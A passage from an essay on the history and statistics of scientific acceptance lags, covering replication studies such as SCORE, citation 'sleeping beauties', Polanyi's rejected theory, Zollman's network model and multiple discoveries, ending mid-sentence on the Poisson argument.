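The entries don't add up to the totals because a field can wait for evidence and a mechanism at the same time. Resistance is the time left over once the other causes of delay have been dated, so any mistake about when the evidence became decisive makes the estimate of resistance wrong too. Someone who thinks Wegener's fossils should have settled the question of continental drift by 1930 will count nearly forty years of resistance where the table has "some". Even so, resistance accounts for less of the delay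 in these cases than their reputation suggests.

High-temperature superconductivity, by contrast, was accepted within a few months. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, and until 1986 no known material did so at more than about 23 degrees above absolute zero. In September 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory reported signs of superconductivity at around 30 degrees in a ceramic, a class of material few physicists would have searched. A group in Tokyo confirmed the result before the end of the year, and by early 1987 American researchers had a related material that worked at 93 degrees. That March, physicists crowded into an all-night session on the subject in New York, and in the autumn Bednorz and Müller received the Nobel Prize.

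The claim that some ceramics superconduct at relatively high temperatures was at least as surprising as the bacterial theory of ulcers, and physicists still disagree about the mechanism forty years later. They accepted the claim quickly because any well-equipped laboratory could mix the powders, bake them and measure the resistance within days. Wegener's evidence for continental drift came from the distant past, and nobody could check it this way. Rival explanations were always available, so the lack of a mechanism counted heavily against him. A missing mechanism seems to delay acceptance mainly when nobody can repeat the observation on demand.

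### Whether opponents convert or die

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Earth scientists accepted continental drift too quickly for this to be literally true in their case. They went from general doubt to general agreement in roughly five years in the 1960s, and if careers last forty years, only about an eighth of a field retires in that time. Even allowing for the field's rapid growth, many of them must have changed their minds.

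In 1978, Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested whether younger scientists had accepted evolution sooner than older ones after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. According to an article in Hektoen International, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869 and found that age made little or no difference. The same article reports that older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones did.

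These tests cover only scientists who put their views in writing, so they would miss an ageing opponent who stopped discussing the matter. They also cover only theories that won. How long acceptance took also depends on which part of a theory one means. Most naturalists accepted within about ten years that species had evolved, but many of them doubted until the 1930s that natural selection was the main cause. One reason was that they lacked a workable theory of heredity, although Mendel had published one seven years after Darwin's book.

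In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to a field after a leading figure dies. They started from 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm collected the papers closest to it in subject. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields. They matched these with 31,142 similar subfields around scientists who had not died, and compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups.

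After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Non-collaborators had been writing about 89% of the papers, so their increase outweighed the decline, and the total rose by a statistically uncertain 5.2%. The new papers were unusually well cited. Among papers that ended up in the most-cited 1% of their year, the increase was about 38%, while there was no increase among the least-cited quarter. Most of the new papers' authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on other literature, and papers that didn't cite the star increased about twice as fast as papers that did.

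Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they preferred not to challenge a leader in the leader's own field, rather than because the stars were blocking their grants and papers. Fewer than 1% of the stars sat on a panel that judged NIH grant applications, and few wrote editorials. Fewer outsiders entered where the star left behind a close-knit group of collaborators, or collaborators with influence over funding or journals.

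The design is strong because the two groups of subfields followed the same path before the deaths, and the rise in outsiders' papers also appears after sudden deaths, for which nobody could have prepared. But the study counts papers and citations. It doesn't record whether anyone had rejected a correct idea while the star was alive, so it can't give a lag in years. It also covers everyday research in a settled area of science, whereas Planck was talking about revolutions. The two sets of results are compatible. Scientists of all ages seem to accept a big claim when the evidence for it becomes strong, but a dominant figure can still discourage people from producing that evidence.

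### Papers that lie uncited for decades

Researchers can use citations to study millions of papers instead of a few famous episodes. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then a burst of citations. Older studies defined sleeping beauties by arbitrary thresholds, such as a minimum number of years asleep, so their counts depended on the thresholds.

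Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a score they call the beauty coefficient. For each paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. In every year up to that peak, they take the distance by which the paper falls short of the line and divide it by that year's citations, or by one if there were none. Adding up the results gives

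*B* = Σ (*l*t − *c*t) / max(1, *c*t)

where *c*t is the number of citations in year *t* and *l*t is the height of the line. For a paper that nobody cites until its peak, this reduces to half the peak number of citations times one less than the number of years. A paper with no citations until ten arrive in year 10 scores 45. One with no citations until fifty arrive in year 50 scores 1,225. If the first paper had received five citations a year before its peak, it would score only 4.5, so even modest early attention nearly removes it from the list.

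One study scored 22.4 million papers from all fields for delayed recognition. The scores vary continuously, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, so the study concludes that delayed recognition is not exceptional. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it more or less rare, and notes that many well-cited papers get most of their credit within three to five years. The disagreement is mostly over words, because long delays are rare but aren't a separate phenomenon. A score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, and a paper with no citations until it received eight in its tenth year would reach that score.

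The most extreme cases slept for a very long time:

| Paper | Published | Awoke |
|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on how substances in solution stick to surfaces | 1906 | 2002 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 |

Hardly any of these years were spent waiting for acceptance. The delay was between a result and a use for it. Chemists used Freundlich's result throughout the twentieth century, and nobody thought Pearson's geometry was wrong. Hummers and Offeman's recipe became valuable when researchers wanted to make graphene in quantity. Physicists argued about the Einstein paper as soon as it came out, and its citations rose in the 1990s when physicists began to use the effect it describes. In about 80% of the top thousand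 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. According to Ke and colleagues, such a paper often starts to be cited because another field suddenly discovers that it is relevant.

Citations also provide no information about papers that are still neglected. Of the 35.2 million papers in the database, nearly 13 million had no citations and therefore no score. Some may contain correct and important ideas. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) recounts that Anthony van Raan, who introduced the term "sleeping beauty", found that a deeply neglected paper's chance of ever being recognized falls rapidly the longer it is neglected. Mendel's paper would probably still be among the 13 million if his successors had not repeated his experiments for their own reasons.

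### Seventeen years from research to practice

Medical research is often said to take 17 years on average to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for the evidence and found 23 papers that estimated the length of some part of this process. Three of them gave a figure of 17 years, but they had measured different things.

Balas and Boren (2000) estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up times from separate studies of different stages. One stage had a range of 6 to 13 years, and including that range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Grant and others (2003) traced the research behind advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations, which spanned 13 to 21 years. In a book on the drug industry, Wratschko (2009) put the time from a drug's discovery to its sale at 10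 to 17 years.

Other estimates in the review vary too widely for a single average to summarize. Clinical testing and approval of a new drug in the United States took 7.5 to 8.2 years. For treatments that eventually became famous, the median time from first description to a highly cited study was 24 years. One study traced the electrocardiogram back 306 years. Morris and colleagues suggest that several estimates may have come out at 17 years because records and citation indexes don't go back far enough to capture longer lags. A single figure doesn't fit *Helicobacter* either, since it took 12 years to reach an official recommendation and doctors took longer to follow it.

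The length of the lag affects the financial return on research as well as patients. Earlier work on heart disease research in Britain estimated that the yearly return from better health was 9% with a lag of 17 years, 13% with a lag of 10 years, and 6% with a lag of 25 years. A later article, *How long does biomedical research take?*, points out that few studies have examined how much of the lag occurs at each stage, which anyone hoping to shorten it would need to know.

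Most of the 17 years is spent on steps other than winning acceptance, such as applying for grants, getting ethical approval, recruiting patients, running trials and waiting for regulators. Much of this happens before there is a result that anyone could accept. Publication adds further delay, especially for trials with negative results. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written in June 2020, asked why a Covid-19 vaccine might take 17 months instead. British regulators approved one that December, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. But the 11 months leaves out decades of earlier work on the vaccine's underlying technology.

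### How the famous cases mislead

People remember Wegener and Mendel because their ideas waited a long time for acceptance. Discussions of how science treats new ideas rarely mention superconductors, which were accepted quickly and leave little story to tell. Suppose that of every hundred correct new ideas, 95 win acceptance in three years and five take forty. The average lag is then just under five years, but an average taken only from the famous cases would be forty. The real proportions are unknown, because nobody has listed the correct ideas of, say, 1950 and followed each one.

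Retelling makes slow cases of acceptance seem even slower. *Publish or perish*, an opinion piece, says of Warren and Marshall that "Nobody believed them". A medical review, *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*, reports that their work met great scepticism at first but was accepted within a few years. Retellings of this kind set a lone hero against a stubborn establishment, so they tend to leave out more ordinary causes of delay, such as a decade of clinical trials.

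There is also an error in the other direction, because every list omits correct ideas that never won acceptance or that died with their authors. These ideas have longer lags than any on record. The calculation above would look worse if there were many of them, but nobody can count them.

A lag measured only on ideas that turned out to be right also leaves out occasions when the doubters were right. Rosenow's theory of infected teeth and tonsils had influential supporters, and patients lost healthy tissue because of it. Medicine also accepted lidocaine too quickly. Morris and colleagues note that doctors gave it to heart attack patients as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it worked. How common such cases are depends on how often new findings are wrong.

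## Measuring how often findings are wrong, and whether caution is worth its delay

The largest recent measurement of how often findings fail comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2019 to learn whether people or machines could tell reliable research claims from unreliable ones. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, which 54 journals published between 2009 and 2018. A replication usually counts as successful if it gives a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. ("Significant" normally means that a result at least this strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.) By this definition, 55.1% of the claims replicated. The figure is 49.3% if each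 paper counts equally, however many of its claims were tested.

Low statistical power doesn't explain most of the failures. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, if that effect existed. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in whatever the researchers were measuring, and 0.10 accounts for 1%. The replication found no significant effect in 40% of the papers, and a significant effect in the opposite direction in nearly 10%.

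The organisers drew 1,500 eligible papers at random, but teams started work on only 198 of them, choosing those they had the money and skills to repeat, so the replicated papers were not a random sample. Teams also replicated only positive results. Studies that overestimate an effect by chance are more likely to get a positive result, so the effects were bound to shrink somewhat on replication. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 of the papers were in education, and chance could easily produce differences of this size.

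Some problems appear before anyone collects new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE's researchers could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They repeated the original analysis for 143 papers and got exactly the same result for 54% of them, and roughly the same for 74%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper reanalyzed the same data, each choosing their own reasonable method. About 74% of these reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size.

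### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of successful replication, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Comparing six of the definitions shows why the share varied so much. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of effect sizes that fit a study's data.

| The replication succeeds if | Papers that passed |
|---|---|
| The original and new data, pooled, show a significant effect | 75% |
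| The new effect is not clearly too small for the original study to have detected | 69% |
| The new effect lies in the range one would predict from the uncertainty of both studies | 51% |
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | 49% |
| The new effect lies within the original study's confidence interval | 39% |
| The original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval | 29% |

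Suppose an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people found 0.10, which are the median sample sizes and effects in SCORE. If there were no effect, a correlation at least as strong as the new one would occur about 2% of the time, so the replication is significant and passes the usual test. Pooling the two studies gives a correlation of about 0.14, which is also significant. The original study would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as the new one, which is enough to pass the second test in the table. The new effect also falls just inside the predicted range. But the replication's confidence interval, about 0.02 to 0.18, excludes 0.25, and the original study's interval, about 0.12 to 0.37, excludes 0.10. This pair of studies therefore passes four tests and fails two.

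Pooling is lenient because every original study in the sample was positive, so the pooled result starts with evidence in its favour. The interval tests are oddly strict, because a replication that finds a much stronger effect than the original also fails them. The best definition depends on the use. Someone testing whether a theory predicts the right direction of an effect can accept a smaller effect, but a government that wants to spend money on the basis of the finding also needs to know the size of the effect.

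A replication can't settle whether a finding is true, however success is defined. A study and its replication may share the same faulty measure, and a replication may fail because it changed something that mattered. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today has to choose between Obama and the current president, and the right choice depends on why the original effect occurred.

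### Predicting which findings will hold

If researchers can already tell which findings are weak, published errors mislead them less than the replication rate suggests. SCORE tested whether they can tell in two ways. In Replication Markets, people traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim would replicate. In repliCATS, small groups discussed a claim and then gave estimates, which the organisers combined. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The markets classified a median of 73% of the claims correctly and the groups 68%, while guessing would get about half right. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives 76% and 78%, which are the scores on each method's best-performing measure. With only 37 replications, a figure of 70% could be off by about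 15 points either way.

Expertise seems to matter less than expected. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) tested how well groups of beginners and groups of more experienced people could predict whether claims from papers about COVID-19 would replicate. The beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced groups 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

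Machines did worse at first. SCORE's teams built three AI systems, and *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that none could separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened the problem to outside teams and judged them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 on the first 132 claims, but all fifteen teams in the next round beat it on 130 new claims, after training on the first round's outcomes. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

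The final round used a different set of studies, on health behaviour, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science reports that 61% of the claims the models rated in the top fifth replicated, against 29% in the bottom fifth. These results overstate how well the teams did, since each team is represented by whichever of its models turned out best. People and machines can both predict replication to some extent, and a journal could use their predictions to decide which papers to check first, but the predictions aren't accurate enough to replace the checking.

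### Earlier projects and other fields

SCORE's rate is close to those of smaller projects before it. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were on average half as large. The New York Times (2026) gives the success rate as 39%, which is based on the replicating teams' own judgement of their results. In economics, 11 of 18 laboratory experiments replicated in a 2016 project. In a 2018 test of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*, 62% replicated (Grens, *Latest Effort to Replicate Psych Studies Yields 62 Percent Success*), so evidently even studies in the most selective journals can fail to replicate.

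Laboratory biology has done no better. The cancer biology project that reported in 2021 planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed 50, from 23 of the papers. Many of the papers left out necessary details, and some authors did not help. Among the positive effects that the teams could measure, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* planned to repeat 60 to 100 biomedical experiments by 2021, each in three laboratories. Its team released results in 2025, and 15% to 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the definition of replication.

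Research on how fruit flies resist infection looks much more reliable. Bruno Lemaitre's laboratory in Lausanne spent six years going through 400 papers from 1959 to 2011 and, according to EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*, identified more than 1,000 claims. Later work had confirmed about 61% of them and contradicted about 7%, and most of the rest had never been tested again. The 61% isn't comparable with SCORE's half, because Lemaitre's team mostly relied on the literature, where a failed attempt may never appear, and older claims have had decades to attract support. But fly researchers also share stocks of mutant flies, so they can easily test a colleague's claim while doing their own experiments.

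Medicine lies in between. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis followed up 45 highly cited clinical studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later, larger studies had contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects in another 16%. No one has run a project like SCORE in physics, where researchers demand far stronger evidence before claiming a discovery. Particle physicists announced the Higgs boson only when chance alone would have produced such a signal about once in 3.5 million tries.

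### Why a significant result can easily be false

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) explained how high error rates could arise even among honest researchers. The share of positive findings that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true (the prior plausibility, π), the power of the studies, and the significance threshold, α, which is the chance that a test of a false hypothesis gives a positive result.

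Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and 100 of them are true, so that π is 10%. With 80% power they detect 80 of the true ones. With a threshold of 5% they also get positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. They publish 125 positive findings, of which 80, or 64%, are true. In general,

PPV = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

If power is only 35%, which is one estimate for the typical psychology study, researchers find 35 true effects and still get 45 false positives, so only 44% of the positive findings are true. Low power therefore makes positive findings less trustworthy, as well as causing researchers to miss true effects.

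The same formula is easier to use with odds. A significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by power divided by α, which is 16 at 80% power and 7 at 35%. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9 after one positive study at 80% power, which is the 64% above. A second, independent positive result at the same power multiplies the odds by 16 again, raising the probability to 97%. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a thousand, such as a guess that one particular gene affects depression, reaches only 1.6% after its first positive result at 80% power.

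This arithmetic assumes that researchers report whatever they find. Those who try several analyses and publish the one that works raise the false positive rate above 5%. Ioannidis models this with *u*, the share of would-be negative results that are reported as positive. If *u* is 10%, the 80 true findings become 82, but the 45 false ones become about 130, and the predictive value at 80% power falls from 64% to 39%. Halving the power to 40%, with no bias, would lower it to only 47%.

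SCORE's results can also be used to estimate how many of the original claims were true. If the replications detected every true effect, and 2.5% of false claims succeeded by chance in the right direction, a success rate of 49.3% would mean that about 48% of the claims were true. But real effects are often smaller than the originals reported, so the replications' actual power was lower than 99.6%. If it was 75%, about 65% of the claims were true. This simple model doesn't explain why SCORE found significant results in the wrong direction in nearly 10% of all papers, since false claims should produce them only about 2.5% of the time. Some effects probably change direction between settings, or some analyses are wrong more often than their authors assume.

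A stricter significance threshold would make findings more reliable. In 2018, 72 researchers proposed a threshold of 0.5% for claims of new discoveries. In the example, that cuts the false findings from 45 to between four and five, and 95% of positive findings would be true. To keep 80% power, though, each study needs about 70% more participants. Without them, power falls to about 50%, and researchers miss 30 more true effects to avoid about 40 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false finding does. A false finding that a drug works does more harm than a missed lead in basic research, which somebody else may soon pick up.

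### What errors cost in time

A false finding wastes the time of everyone who builds on it. If a project depends on three earlier findings, each with an independent 64% chance of being true, there is about a 26% chance that all three are. Experts in a field often know which results to ignore. ReproSci's *Fly immunity*, the website of Lemaitre's project, notes that later papers discreetly contradict wrong claims or ignore them, so newcomers may plan research around claims that experts know to avoid. Outsiders from other fields, who often bring useful ideas, face the same risk.

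Some errors have led to large bodies of research. In 2003 a prominent study reported that a variant of one gene made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events, and hundreds of papers on the gene followed. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues examined 18 candidate genes for depression, including that one, with data from as many as 443,000 people, and found that they were no more strongly linked to depression than genes picked at random. Other findings go unchecked for a long time. The New York Times reports that archaeologists dated a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile to about 14,500 years ago, far earlier than any other trace of people in the Americas. Archaeologists relied on that date for decades, and almost fifty years passed before an independent team repeated the dating. In 2026 that team put the occupation at 4,200 to 8,200 years ago, which the original team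 disputes.

Findings that fail to replicate are also still cited. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More than Replicable Ones*, compared papers from the psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science* replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results.

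The first part of the claim rests on a small sample, in which a few famous papers can move the average a great deal. The claim that failed replications make no difference has held up better in later studies. Paul von Hippel (2022) followed 98 of the psychology papers and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cory Clark and colleagues (2023) studied a larger set of 228 papers that had failed to replicate and found an average decline in citations of 14%, which grew over time. So the community does correct itself, but slowly. Some authors presumably cite a failed paper for its method or as history, not to endorse it.

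Checking findings is slow. SCORE needed 865 researchers and seven years, and replicating 274 claims was one part of that project. Researchers now publish more than ten million papers a year, up from just under four million in 2000, and the Center for Open Science warns that the number of reviewers has not kept pace. Most claims will never be formally replicated and will be tested, if at all, when someone needs to use them.

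### Frontier papers and textbook knowledge

A common reply is that new papers are unreliable and settled knowledge is not. The physicist John Ziman wrote in *Reliable Knowledge* (1978) that the physics in undergraduate textbooks is 90% true and the physics in research journals 90% false. He meant the numbers as a provocation, but the odds calculation supports the general idea. A claim that starts with a one in ten chance of being true is 97% likely to be true after it passes two good independent tests. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, says frontier research involves "lots of false starts". If every new claim in a field held up, its researchers would probably be testing only things they already knew.

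The reply works only if researchers publish failed tests. Suppose many teams test a false claim with 80% power at the 5% threshold. A reader who trusts the literature should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16 for each positive result and divide them by almost 5 for each negative one. If researchers publish everything, the negative results soon outweigh the positive ones. If they publish every positive result but fewer than about 9% of the negative ones, the published evidence raises the odds on average, and additional studies make the false claim look more certain. Silas Nissen and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2016 with a fuller model of how claims become accepted facts. In the papers that SCORE examined for this purpose, about 90% of results were significant, which is hard to explain unless negative results are going unreported.

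Psychologists may have gone through this with ego depletion, the idea that using willpower on one task leaves less of it for the next. A 2010 review of nearly 200 experimental tests supported the idea overall, and it appeared in textbooks. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero.

The number of supporting papers is therefore a poorer guide to whether knowledge is settled than whether other people's work would fail if the claim were false. Engineers who built satellites on a wrong theory of gravity would lose them, and a chemist who relied on a wrong atomic weight would find that her results didn't match her calculations. Ego depletion faced few tests of this kind, because a psychologist who assumed it and got a null result could blame the experiment. Textbook physics and chemistry pass easily, while a textbook claim in social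 psychology may be supported only by the papers it cites.

### Polanyi's rejected theory

The main argument for slow acceptance is that many new claims are wrong, so a field has reason to resist them. Polanyi made this argument in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* (1963) about a rejection that had harmed him. In 1914 he had begun to publish a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He supposed that the surface attracts gas molecules with a force that depends only on their distance from it, so that a thick layer of compressed gas can build up. A few years later Irving Langmuir proposed that the gas forms a layer one molecule thick, held in place by electrical forces at the surface.

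Langmuir's account fitted the physics of the time much better than Polanyi's. Chemists had just learned how far electrical forces explain the structure of matter, and the first layer of molecules should have screened such forces from anything beyond it. Around 1921 Fritz Haber invited Polanyi to present his theory in Berlin, with Albert Einstein in the audience. Haber and Einstein told him he had disregarded what scientists knew about matter. Polanyi later wrote that his career had barely survived the occasion. In 1930 Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain a kind of attraction between molecules that is hardly screened by molecules in between, which removed the main objection. Polanyi and London published this together, but most chemists kept ignoring the theory for about another twenty years.

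Polanyi didn't think the scientists had behaved badly. He argued that there must always be a generally accepted view of the nature of things, and that scientists must presume that evidence against it is invalid, even when they can't explain it away. Otherwise they would spend their time on an endless supply of anomalies, nearly all of which lead nowhere. Rayleigh's hydrogen experiments produced one such anomaly. Polanyi accepted this presumption even though it had worked against him, and he acknowledged that dissenters run a serious professional risk.

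Polanyi's argument for caution holds when claims against an established view are rarely true. If one in a hundred is true, a single positive result at 80% power raises the probability that a claim is true to only about 14%, and a scientist who ignores such claims will be right about six times in seven. Einstein and Haber were in roughly this position in 1921. But the argument weakens as evidence accumulates, and it doesn't cover the years after 1930, when the objection to Polanyi's theory had gone and scientists still didn't examine it. A presumption against new claims protects a field only if scientists drop it once the reasons for it disappear. Polanyi says little about how they would notice that the reasons had disappeared, and his own case suggests that they may not.

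He also treats disbelief and neglect as equivalent. The community could have disbelieved his theory while paying a few people to keep testing it, as Kitcher's well-run community would.

### Zollman's network model

Kevin Zollman gave a different defence of slowness, using a model in which communities that share less information make fewer mistakes. He presented it in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and developed it in 2010, using the ulcer case as an illustration.

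Each simulated scientist chooses between an old treatment, which works half the time, and a new one that works either slightly more or slightly less often. In fact the new one is better and works 50.1% of the time, but the scientists consider 49.9% equally possible in principle. Each starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. Then every round goes as follows:

- A scientist who is more than 50% confident in the new treatment tries it on 1,000 patients. The others use the old one, which teaches them nothing, because they already know how well it works.
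- Everyone sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
- Everyone updates their confidence by Bayes' rule.

If the new treatment has worked *k* times in *n* trials, the rule multiplies the odds in its favour by

(0.501 / 0.499)^(2*k* − *n*)

Suppose five of ten scientists try the new treatment in the first round. They should see about 2,505 successes in 5,000 trials, which would multiply the odds that the new treatment is better by 1.04. But they might see only 2,434, and the probability of a result at least that poor is about 2%. The odds would then fall to 59% of what they were. If all ten scientists share their results with one another, they all see this one, and anyone who was less than 63% confident stops using the new treatment. With fewer people testing it, another unlucky round can lead the rest to stop too. Once nobody is more than 50% confident, no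 one produces further evidence, and the community stays wrong permanently.

If the ten scientists are instead arranged in a circle, each sees only the results of two neighbours, so the same bad luck reaches fewer people at once. Somebody elsewhere in the circle probably keeps testing, and the good results eventually spread back. In Zollman's simulations, the circle reached the truth more often than the fully connected group but took longer. He concluded that a community needs diversity of opinion that lasts long enough to gather the evidence, but not forever. In 2010 he showed that stubbornness can have the same effect. If scientists start with strong opinions, the fully connected community does better. A community with both strong opinions and poor communication may take extremely long to agree.

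This gives acceptance lags a possible benefit that Polanyi had not considered. Opponents who are slow to give up and laboratories that haven't heard the news keep testing alternatives. But the size of the benefit depends on the model's parameters. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested this in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) by varying the number of scientists, the number of trials per round and the gap between the two treatments. Less communication helped only when the problem was hard because the gap was tiny, the community was small or there was little data. Otherwise, nearly every network reached the right answer, and the poorly connected ones took longer.

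The formula shows why the range is so narrow. If the new treatment works 51% of the time instead of 50.1%, and the alternative hypothesis is 49%, the first round's 5,000 trials should give about 2,550 successes. That multiplies the odds by about 55, so anyone who started with more than 2% confidence in the new treatment now prefers it. Most real effects that researchers care about are larger than this. Even SCORE's weak median correlation of 0.10 corresponds to success rates of roughly 55% against 45%, a gap that a single study of 545 people would normally be enough to detect in Zollman's model.

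In practice, such a study often doesn't settle the question because its results are biased or its setting differs, and the model leaves out both problems. If everyone relies on the same biased study, more communication could again do harm, which may be a better reason for caution than bad luck. Adding complications to the model has not produced a general rule, however. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed several of Zollman's assumptions and found that the effect of connectedness depended heavily on which ones they changed. Experiments with people also conflict. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found that partly connected groups made more progress on a problem that needed a combination of different solutions. In a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, groups with more efficient communication did better at searching for the highest point on a map.

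Scientists can also avoid Zollman's trap without withholding results from each other. The community gets stuck only because everyone stops testing the new treatment at the same time. If two of the ten scientists always test it, whatever they believe, evidence keeps arriving and everyone can share it immediately. A funding agency can arrange this by paying for some work on unpopular theories, and the replication grants that the NIH announced in 2026 could do something similar for accepted theories.

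The value of caution therefore depends on how hard a finding is to check. If a finding has a 64% chance of being true, a positive replication raises that to 97%, so a field that can replicate within weeks has little reason to wait years before believing a claim. Physicists accepted ceramic superconductors within months on this basis, and mathematicians can be even more certain of a proof that a computer has checked line by line. A presumption against surprising claims is much more useful where a check requires a ten-year trial or a new instrument. Much of the delay in Polanyi's case after 1930 didn't come from waiting on a check, since chemists could have repeated his experiments at any time.

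## Judging how much depends on a few individuals

Acceptance lags don't include the time before someone had the idea. People disagree about how much longer the idea would have taken without that person. One view is that once a field has the knowledge and tools for a discovery, another scientist will soon make it if the first doesn't. The opposing view is that some insights need a rare mind, and that a field can go without them for decades even when everything else is in place. One way to judge how much a discovery depended on its discoverer is to estimate how much later someone else would have made it if the discoverer had died young. If the delay would usually be a few years, the scientific community depends little on its best members, but if it would often be fifty years, a few people determine how fast science advances.

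### Discoveries made more than once

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1963 Morley saw how to test sea-floor spreading without knowing that Vine and Matthews had seen it too. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), they gathered these from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and don't depend on any single inventor.

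The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961 with a list of 264 multiple discoveries. He claimed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once, rather than multiples, need explaining. He thought many discoveries look single because other people working toward them stopped when they heard the news.

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a genius as equivalent to a considerable number of less talented scientists, who between them would eventually have made the same discoveries. Its best example is the physicist Lord Kelvin. Some 30 other scientists, several of them famous themselves, also made at least 32 of his discoveries.

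The lists include only ideas that somebody found, so they can't show how many went unfound. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that many entries group different inventions under one name. "The electric railway", for example, which Ogburn and Thomas credit to at least six men, is a purpose that several different machines could serve. Merton conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, and that nobody has properly identified these because historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed. His claim about single discoveries is also hard to test, since one can always suppose that someone else was about to make the same discovery.

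Discoveries that hardly anyone heard about provide a better test, because the time until somebody else made them shows how long science needed without the first discoverer. Henry Cavendish, a reclusive English scientist, left much of his work unpublished when he died in 1810. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton used him to argue that discoveries don't depend on individual minds, since others later made the same ones. But Coulomb found how electrical force weakens with distance about 12 years after Cavendish did, and Ohm found Ohm's law about 46 years after him. Others took 34 years to rediscover Mendel's ratios and 29 years to rediscover Grete Hermann's objection to von Neumann's proof.

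These four waits average about 30 years. Four hand-picked cases prove little, and they can't include discoveries that nobody ever repeated. Still, they give some support to both views, since other people later made all four discoveries, but only one of them within twenty years.

### The Poisson argument

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, put the case for inevitability into numbers in 1963. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up and grab one at random. The apples are ideas and the men are scientists. On average there is one man per apple, but some apples attract two or three and others none. The chance that exactly *n* people reach for the same idea follows the Poisson distribution,

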